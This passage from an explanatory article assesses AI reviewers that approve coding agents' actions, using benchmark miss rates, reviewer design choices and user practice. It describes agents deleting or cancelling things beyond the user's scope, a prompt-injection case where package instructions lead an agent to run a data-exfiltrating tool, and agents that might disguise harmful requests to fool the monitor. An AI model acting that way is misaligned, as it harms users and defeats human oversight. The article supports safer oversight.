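The researchers took the statements of users' limits from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. Real users won't state their limits so well, and the researchers didn't test partial or mistaken statements. The benchmark also consists of deliberately ambiguous requests, so its miss rates don't describe everyday work.

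The low rates in these tests are compatible with Anthropic's 89 per cent. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could recognise them without knowing much about the task, but an out-of-scope action can look like one the user wanted. If a developer at the ticket company asks an agent to remove old test databases, the command that deletes a colleague's database differs from the right one only in the name. To see the danger, the reviewer has to know whose database it is and that the developer meant only their own.

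The developer knows what they meant, and no reviewer can look that up. They could check every deletion request themselves, but writing "only databases I created" at the start takes a few seconds and also guides the agent. An agent can also ask about the limits, but Anthropic says that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Auto mode therefore gives users fewer chances to state the scope, even though it relies on a clear scope more than any other setting.

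### Information and judgment still matter

A reviewer that has the rule also needs facts to apply it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models as reviewers with the same procedure. When the scope was stated, the models missed 9 per cent of out-of-scope actions, and 2 per cent when they could also read the results of the agent's earlier actions. Access to those earlier results made almost no difference when the scope was missing, because the fact that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if the user's limit is unknown.

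The effect was largest when an agent cancelled a job by its number. When the models had the rule but not the earlier results, they missed 60 per cent of wrong cancellations, compared with 4 per cent when they could read who owned the job. Anthropic hides those results from its reviewer to protect it from prompt injection, which in this case also makes ordinary mistakes harder to catch.

Having software check the facts may avoid this conflict. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. Software could look up a job's owner in the same way, without giving the reviewer a whole page of text that an attacker might have written.

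Codex's reviewer made another kind of mistake. It rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. It justified almost all of these approvals partly by saying that the action was small or reversible, which might not be a good enough reason for a colleague whose files had disappeared.

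### What is the fair comparison?

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that critics should compare an AI reviewer with the people who actually answer approval requests. An attentive expert may well do better, but few users read every request that closely, and those who find the requests tiresome may switch them off. Anthropic says a reviewer that misses 17 per cent of overreaching actions is a large improvement for someone who had bypassed all permission checks, but accepts that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

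Suppose a person catches 95 per cent of overreaching actions when reading carefully and none when reading carelessly. To match an AI reviewer that catches 83 per cent, they would have to read about seven out of every eight requests carefully. Some people might manage that with ten requests a day, but hardly anyone would with 300.

The argument is strongest for dangerous commands, which the companies have tested most. For out-of-scope actions, nobody has yet tested people on the AmPermBench requests. Yan's participants blocked a larger share of excessive actions and a smaller share of necessary ones than the three products did on AmPermBench when no scope was stated. But the participants judged different actions, in a short session where excessive ones were common. In a fair test, people would write their own requests and then judge the resulting actions during a normal working day.

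Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that AI reviewers are better than constant approval requests. But he notes that Anthropic's reviewer allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence about prompt injection. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, using a malicious tool that sends out all the data it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, because the command looks like a normal part of the job.

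He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This protects the user even when every reviewer is fooled. If the sandbox holds no customer records, the malicious tool can't send them anywhere. A token that could only manage web addresses would also have saved the PocketOS database, no matter who reviewed the command.

The drawback of restricting an agent's access is that many useful tasks need dangerous access. Someone has to be able to change the ticket company's live database, and an agent that can't reach the company's email can't answer it. Anthropic also describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability has to be configured. It makes sense to first remove whatever access the task doesn't need, and then have a reviewer examine what the agent does with the rest. OpenAI similarly advises that if the reviewer gets too many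 routine requests, users should adjust the sandbox or write narrow permission rules instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

Anthropic still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a marketing article on Anthropic's site, describes some customers who do so. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session can change live systems and checks each action by hand. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

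Those engineers chose a few kinds of action that they could recognise in advance, so their attention is more likely to last. An approval from someone who has just switched to manual review for a risky job is worth more than someone's hundredth approval of the afternoon.

### What is lost when no person decides

An AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. In the study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, each product's agent and reviewer used models from the same company, and in Qwen Code both used the same model. If both take "old bookings" to include last month's, the reviewer will approve deleting them for the same reason the agent proposed it.

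Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in one task out of 100, and a reviewer independently misses 17 per cent of such actions. About 17 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks would get through. If the reviewer shares the agent's misunderstanding in half of the harmful cases and always approves those, the number rises to about 59.

The study doesn't show how often a shared way of thinking causes AI reviewers to miss actions, because most misses came from rules the reviewers hadn't been given. A reviewer model from another company might help with shared habits, but it wouldn't supply a missing rule. All nine models in the common procedure missed many out-of-scope actions until the researchers stated the scope.

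An agent might also hide its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer isn't designed to stop such an agent, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. A person reading approval requests would face the same difficulty.

Responsibility is harder to assign when no person has approved the action. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman told Vorwerck. That is reasonable for an engineer who chose auto mode and could have turned it off, but less so for a new employee whose company switched it on for everyone. As with Cigna's signatures, responsibility should lie with whoever had control, which here means whoever decided which actions the AI reviewer may approve and what the agent can access. Where the law requires a human decision, an AI reviewer's approval can't replace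 it.

A company that uses an AI reviewer should record which rules and which version of the reviewer applied to each action. Otherwise, after an accident, a manager may be unable to find out whether someone loosened a rule, the reviewer made a mistake, or the action never reached the reviewer.

People also lose track of what the agent is doing. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. Zhou could read the code in the morning but hadn't followed the choices behind it.

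A developer who is asked to approve a connection to the payment system at least learns that the agent is working on payments, though approval requests were never a very good way to stay informed, as the 910 testers who approved a dangerous command show. When an AI reviewer handles these requests instead and then blocks three actions in a row, a developer who has followed none of the work must suddenly decide whether the fourth is safe.

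Staying involved doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked through a data set with an AI agent and recommended a policy. On each of four questions about method, a coin flip decided which of two defensible answers the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

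More than half of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Both answers were defensible, so the analysts weren't accepting errors, but the coin toss had decided most of the choices they believed they had made.
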